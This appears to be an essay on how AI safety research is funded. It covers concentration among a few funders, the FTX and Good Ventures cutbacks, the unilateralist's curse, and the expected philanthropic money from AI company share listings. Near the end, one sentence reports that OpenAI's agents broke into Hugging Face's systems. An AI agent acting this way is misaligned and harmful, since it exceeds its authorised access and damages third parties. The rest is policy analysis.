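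Grants to the companies' critics are better evidence that a financial stake doesn't have to determine what a funder supports. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet Manifund lists speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. These would probably lower the value of his shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, has also supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer, the institute is unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic stock.

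Such grants counteract selection only if they fund enough research, and the training of enough newcomers, to balance what the companies support. A few grants to campaigners could make a funder look independent while nearly all the money for technical research went to agendas that companies already favor.

### What evidence would show capture

A sign of capture would be researchers changing what they work on when their source of funding changes but the evidence doesn't. A drift towards the companies' favourite agendas wouldn't prove capture by itself, because those agendas might deserve more work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) measures researchers' ties to industry, whether companies invest selectively in particular people, and whether work with industry ties favours certain topics. Someone could usefully measure the same things in alignment research.

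Donations from Anthropic's staff could provide a natural experiment if researchers record what each organisation works on before the money arrives. Suppose 40 per cent of projects now belong to agendas that companies favour. Three years later, the share is 60 per cent among groups that took the donations and 42 per cent among groups that refused them, though both had read the same papers. The evidence alone would not explain the 18-point gap. If both shares had risen to 60 per cent, better results or a general fashion would be a more likely explanation.

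Tracking individual researchers would help to separate selection from pressure. If most researchers kept their agendas and the change came from new hires, funders changed the field by selecting people. If the same researchers switched agendas soon after receiving money, they may have been trying to please the funder. A study could also compare how often funders renew grants after welcome and unwelcome results, which would catch cases like Winkle's.

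But organisations that accept a donor's money may have already agreed with the donor, and their interests might have changed anyway. Two experiments would avoid this problem. To test for selection, evaluators paid by company-linked donors and evaluators paid by others could score the same anonymous proposals. If the first group consistently preferred agendas that suit the companies, its grants would steer the field even if every applicant were honest. To test for pressure, a pooled fund could approve a set of projects and then randomly assign each one company or independent money. Any later difference in what the two groups studied or reported would be due to the source of the money.

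## What follows when most of the money comes from a few sources

A field can depend too heavily on one funder even when none of its funders has a stake in the results. Researchers can pursue only the work that somebody pays for, and a funder can keep hedging only while it has money and remains interested in the subject. AI safety gets more than half of its listed philanthropic money from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

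### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund keeps a public digest of the field's funders. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last three rows are calculated from them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
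| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Largest funder's share | 72% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

To find the effective number of funders, write each funder's share of the total as *s*, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the result:

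1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Four funders with a quarter of the money each count as four. If one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.1. Unlike the earlier count of independent judges, this number depends only on how the money is divided, so three funders with equal shares count as three even if they always agree.

By this measure, the field had the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders in 2025 and has three in 2026. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending, but the other funders' combined spending grew faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

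Some of that growth is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, and the foundation's $250 million for the year is Manifund's estimate. Without the foundation's money, the largest share in 2026 would be 62 per cent and the effective number 2.4, so about half of the improvement depends on a funder that hasn't published its grants. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, and its $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million to AI and other causes.

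Coefficient Giving's own figures differ a little from Manifund's. In its September 2026 update, it reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's $409 million is the total for two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. With $351 million instead, the largest share in 2025 would be 69 per cent and the effective number 2.0.

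The table also counts some money twice, because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving, for example, made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that is one of the four smaller funders. One donor can also supply money in several rows. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's billion, nearly all of which comes from him and Tuna, raises the couple's share from 54 to 56 per cent.

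The biggest omissions from Manifund's table are government funding and the AI companies' own research. It leaves out the UK government's pooled fund for alignment, a new American government programme for university research on AI safety, and computing power worth $250 million that Nvidia has promised to British safety researchers over five years. It also leaves out the salaries of the hundreds of people who work on alignment inside companies, and Coefficient Giving's share would be much smaller if these were counted. But companies won't pay a researcher whose agenda none of them wants, so the table of philanthropic funding is more relevant for the agendas that most need a hedge. However, the table covers AI policy and training programmes as well as alignment research, and nobody has published a similar one for each agenda.

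### If the largest budget were halved

If Coefficient Giving had halved its AI safety budget in 2025, the listed funders would have given 36 per cent less in total. If it did so in 2026, the loss would be 27 per cent. To fill the gap, the other funders combined would have had to give 130 per cent more in 2025, and would have to give 59 per cent more in 2026.

The field has therefore become less fragile in proportional terms, but the gap in dollars has grown from about $205 million to $500 million, more than the OpenAI Foundation and Longview together expect to give this year. Organisations have hired staff and signed leases based on the larger budget, and a grantee with two years of salaries to pay isn't helped by the fall in its funder's share of the field.

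Halving the largest budget in 2026 would also raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 4.8. The field would look more diversified only because it had lost funding. The effective number should therefore be read alongside total funding, and adding funders is a better way to raise the effective number than shrinking one.

Percentages of the whole budget also don't show how cuts affect small agendas. Suppose a funder spends 2 per cent of its budget on agent foundations and supplies 90 per cent of that agenda's money. If it drops the agenda, its budget barely changes, but the agenda loses 90 per cent of its funding. A hedge usually contains several such small bets, and a busy funder can easily cut them because each cut saves its leaders time and few grantees lose their jobs.

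When most of the money comes from a few sources, differences in researchers' judgment give little protection, because most researchers will need other work when their grants end. Some will join a larger agenda that still has money, and their successors will train there. If a new funder appears five years later, there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work that lost its funding.

### How a funder's money can disappear

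The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund's whole team resigned in November 2022 as FTX collapsed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its existing commitments. They also had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded it. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the resignation letter the next day.

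All the fund's grantees depended on one company's solvency, however well the team had divided its money among different approaches. The fund could no longer keep its promises, although nobody there had changed their mind about any project. Some grantees had probably turned down other offers or left jobs because of those promises.

Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, and nothing similar is known about any large AI safety funder today. But a foundation can also lose its money without fraud if it holds most of its wealth in one company and the share price falls. Funders can limit that danger by selling shares early and paying multi-year grants in advance, so that grantees have time to find other support.

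### How a funder can change its mind

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, ended part of its hedge although it was solvent. It announced that it would leave several small areas that it had supported through Open Philanthropy. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Good Ventures said that so many areas were too much for its leaders to manage, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in and had time for. It made the decision itself rather than leaving it to the Open Philanthropy staff who recommended its grants, and it accepted that it was probably giving up valuable opportunities.

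Moskovitz answered questions in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post that shared the announcement. He said that each additional area took energy and attention, which he had in shorter supply than money, and that he would prefer people who felt strongly about those areas to take them over. One commenter's list of the affected areas they knew of included no technical alignment agenda. It named wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, gene editing and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could matter morally).

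For some grantees the effect was much larger than 5 per cent. According to a reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Good Ventures' money for invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

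More than a year after the announcement, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Changing course when new evidence calls for it is a strength of deliberate hedging. The reversal did less good here because researchers who had lost their funding in the meantime couldn't simply resume their work.

The episode also shows that a large hedger needs both its staff and its donors to stay convinced. Even if Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees thought a project was an excellent bet, it still depended on whether Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to support it. They were entitled to decide, since it was their money, but grantees needed another funder to turn to.

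A dominant funder can also affect whether other sources of funding exist. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to attract new donors. Another commenter replied that Jaan Tallinn, who already gave through these schemes, was the natural person to pay for them, and that Open Philanthropy's money wouldn't have made them more independent. Habryka said he had wanted help with development costs, not money to give away. Moskovitz said he wanted more diverse funding too, regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility. He said he had felt that more diverse funding was on its way when FTX arrived, and had become fixated on the problem again when FTX collapsed.

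### When the funder stays

A dominant funder can narrow a field without withdrawing any money. The best-known complaint about this came from Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. In a memo that *The New York Times* reported in February 2008, he warned that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He compared the leading malaria researchers to a cartel, because their funding was linked and each had an interest in protecting the others' work. He wrote that this made independent reviewers increasingly hard to find. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, disagreed, saying that it didn't hold scientists captive and encouraged plenty of outside review.

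Part of the dispute concerned giving infants preventive malaria drugs, which the foundation supported and Kochi thought the evidence didn't yet justify. In 2010 the World Health Organization recommended the treatment for parts of Africa, so the foundation may well have been right, but that doesn't answer Kochi's complaint. If nearly every qualified reviewer depends on the same funder, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewers agree because of the evidence or because disagreeing could put their funding at risk. Outside review solves this only if the reviewers can offend the foundation without that risk.

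We don't know how many alignment researchers hold back criticism of Coefficient Giving for fear of losing a grant. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka described a chilling effect, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had unintentionally caused one. An anonymous survey could measure this better than anecdotes can, by asking researchers whether they had dropped a project or softened a criticism because of what a funder might think.

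### The case for several large funders

One remedy is to have several large funders that decide separately. An adviser to wealthy donors argued for this in 2026, saying he would rather add a separate organisation the size of Coefficient Giving than double Coefficient Giving itself, even though the total money would be the same.

He has a financial interest in the conclusion, since he advises major donors on where to give and manages a small global health fund. He discloses this and tells readers to discount his argument for it. Much of the argument can be checked against other evidence.

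He thinks the number of grantmakers matters less than how much grantees depend on any one of them. For many organisations, no other funder could take over if Coefficient Giving left, so one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether they survive. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. A grantee who asks that question may drop an unusual project before any funder sees it, so the project would not appear in any grants database.

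He also doubts that one organisation can be good at every kind of grant. A seed grant of $100,000 needs a quick decision and tolerance for failure, while a grant of $100 million needs long scrutiny. Coefficient Giving's AI grants already range from $12,000 to $160 million. In September 2026 it handed a programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which decides on small grants within days.

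If, to use invented odds, every large funder has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing or abandoning the field in a given year, a field with one funder has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its money. A field with two independent funders, each supplying half the money, has a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it and an 18 per cent chance of losing half. The average loss is 10 per cent in both cases. Having two funders is still better because the first half of a field's money usually does more good than the second half, and because a surviving funder can keep the most promising teams together.

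A second funder also helps good agendas that look bad to most people. If each judge has the same 80 per cent chance as before of dismissing a good agenda, adding a second independent funder raises the chance that somebody backs it from 20 to 36 per cent. That is a useful improvement, but the agenda would still be more likely than not to go unfunded.

The dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, agrees with much of this. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which it published in October 2025 under its old name, said that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's philanthropic money and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving said it had been slow to recognise that more capable AI models made technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made some independent grants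 in the meantime.

It also gave practical reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to support some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. A European policy group is more credible when it has European donors, and a conservative one when it has conservative donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If such a grantee limits Good Ventures to half of its income, every extra dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

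For these reasons Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically direct outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has an interest in saying this because it wants donors to use its advice, but money from elsewhere does seem to be scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for new staff, its head of AI governance wrote that good organisations can have funding gaps that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fill, and that one reason is that grantees are trying to diversify their funding.

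### What a second large funder would cost

New foundations would need experienced grantmakers, who are scarce, and might hire them from existing funders. Manifund's estimates for the listed funders add up to about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, including 75 at Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired a science grantmaker from Coefficient Giving and the former head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, each month a grantmaker spends between jobs delays at least $2.5 million in grants.

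Hiring from the same small group also weakens the main reason for having a second funder, because both funders may reject the same agendas. The adviser answers that plenty of talented people have never worked in this community, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That is a strong reply for global health but a weaker one for alignment, since few aid workers can judge an interpretability proposal. A new alignment funder could instead recruit scientists from universities and staff from government research agencies, and pair them with technical advisers who disagree with each other.

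A second organisation would also duplicate overheads, since it would need its own lawyers and accountants. Of Coefficient Giving's 217 staff, 119 work on grants and the rest on functions such as operations and communications. The new foundation's early grants would probably be worse, too. These drawbacks are mostly temporary and look modest beside a budget of $1 billion a year. They would matter much more for a donor with $5 million, who should probably use an existing fund.

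The adviser also concedes that funders may pay twice for the same thing. If two foundations each give $1 million to a project that needed only one of the grants, the second million goes unspent or pays for something less useful. A project can also go unfunded because each foundation waits for the other. Coefficient Giving's head of AI governance suspected that outsiders sometimes thought an organisation needed money when it had just won a large grant they hadn't heard about. Funders can prevent most of this by telling each other what they have paid for, and they can keep their judgements separate because they don't have to share their opinions of the applicants.

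### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection concerns projects that could do harm. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether such a project goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The S-process has the same risk within a single fund.

Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each funder estimates its value with an error drawn from a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pays for it if the estimate is above 0. A single funder then makes this mistake 16 per cent of the time. With more funders whose errors are independent, the chances are:

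| Number of funders | At least one backs the project | At least two back it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | n/a |
| 2 | 29% | 3% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% |
| 15 | 93% | 71% |

The adviser replies that the field is unlikely to have more than about fifteen large funders. But if fifteen funders never talked, at least one would almost certainly fund the harmful project. His better point is that they can share their estimates. If five funders averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would back the project only 1.3 per cent of the time, far less often than a lone funder would. A single dominant funder avoids the curse but has no peer to point out its mistakes.

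A drawback of averaging is that it also removes unpopular agendas, as it would in a committee. Requiring a second supporter has a similar effect. If five independent funders each have an 80 per cent chance of dismissing a good agenda, at least one backs it 67 per cent of the time, but two or more do so only 26 per cent of the time.

So it makes sense to require more agreement for some projects than for others. Most alignment research wastes only money and some people's time if it fails, so one supporter should be enough. A project that might help someone misuse AI or make dangerous systems more capable should need agreement from others. It is hard to decide which projects belong in which group, because an enthusiast who overlooks the harm won't ask for a second opinion. It would be safer to let any funder ask for a joint review before the money goes out.

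The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something like this in 2026. According to Manifund, the fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed about whether they would do more good than harm. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The opinions weren't binding, and the fund later had to correct earlier messages saying the panel could veto grants. The panel is a promising compromise for disputed projects, but it can't help when nobody has noticed a danger.

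### The money expected from AI companies

There may soon be enough money to set up several new large funders. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the Anthropic founders' pledged donations at $112 billion, based on the listing price. A planned public benefit fund would get 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at that price.

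Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that planned listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith reports that spending a tenth of this each year would come to almost $40 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving compared that to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it would be less than a tenth of all American giving. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

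If 5 per cent of that yearly spending went to AI safety, it would equal the total in the 2026 table. But nobody has to spend the money on AI safety, or spend it at all. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. One historian of philanthropy told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. At least one Anthropic founder plans to support a savings scheme for American children. Announced funding may not arrive either. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but according to Manifund this doesn't seem to have happened.

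Existing funders couldn't distribute the full amount quickly. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together directed roughly $1.4 billion in 2025 across all causes. The adviser doubts that large grantmakers can more than double their giving each year, which would limit these two to about $2.8 billion in 2026. If donors send them much more than that, the excess will probably sit in an account. Donors therefore have a reason to build new organisations even if they fully trust Coefficient Giving's judgement.

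### Would new donors think differently?

New donors can diversify a field's money without diversifying the judgement about how to spend it. Coefficient Giving says that other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. This makes its grantees less dependent on one couple's fortune. But if the new donors follow its recommendations, they won't fund an agenda that its staff dismiss. In 2026 it was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some of whom had billions to give.

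Moskovitz paid for 46 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, but the fund's own evaluators judged the projects. His money reached some grantees through people who might disagree with Coefficient Giving, but the fund also became more dependent on his wealth and his willingness to keep giving.

Anthropic's donors may well think much as existing funders do. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The effective altruism movement shaped Coefficient Giving, and some Anthropic executives have signed the movement's best-known giving pledge. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

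Thirty people are a tiny part of a company with 5,300 employees, though, and founders' views matter more than most because they own so much. Berger told Smith that he had basically no idea how much of the money his organisation would receive, because the donors are a group of individuals. He has also said that he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. If seven founders each set up a foundation, the field could gain more independent judgement than it has ever had, provided they recruited different people, but it would gain mainly money if they all hired the same advisers.

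A second funder that agreed with Coefficient Giving about everything would still protect grantees if Coefficient Giving went bankrupt or its leaders ran out of time, but it wouldn't help the agendas that both funders reject.

### Would new donors hold different assets?

That protection is weaker when funders hold similar assets. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If the next wave of donors pays for such work with Anthropic and OpenAI shares, a crash in their price could shrink many budgets at once.

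In the example of two funders that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independence kept the risk of losing both to 1 per cent. Suppose instead there is a 60 per cent chance that both depend on the same thing, such as AI share prices, and would fail together, and a 40 per cent chance that they are independent. The risk of losing both rises to 6.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the field had only one funder.

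The largest existing funder is less exposed to Anthropic than new donors would be. In November 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, and valued the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million. That stake has since become much more valuable. At 0.8 per cent of the company, the upper limit that Protos cites, it would be worth $12 billion at the listing price, though the real figure may be far lower. If the stake is near that limit, more than a third of the couple's combined wealth could now depend on Anthropic, unless they have sold shares.

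One argument for holding AI shares is that they should rise if AI progresses faster than investors expect. Alignment research would then be more urgent, and a donor who held the shares would have more to give. If progress stalls and the shares fall, the field may need less money. But shares can also fall because of a serious accident, a war or a rise in interest rates, none of which makes alignment less important. After an accident, donors would have less money just when researchers needed it most. A donor who finds the argument convincing could keep some AI shares and still hold enough in safer assets to cover several years of grants.

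A few newer funders get their money from other sources. Astralis pools donations from more than a dozen people in several countries, lets no single donor dominate and refuses money from the main AI companies and their employees. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund. Both are much smaller than Coefficient Giving, but a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can apply to Beckers's fund at any time and expect a first response within about three weeks.

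Donors who hold Anthropic shares could add more independence than these funds if they sell many of their shares once they are allowed to. They could give part of the money to existing funders and use the rest to set up foundations with their own staff, including some people who have never worked for Coefficient Giving. They could start looking for those people before spring.
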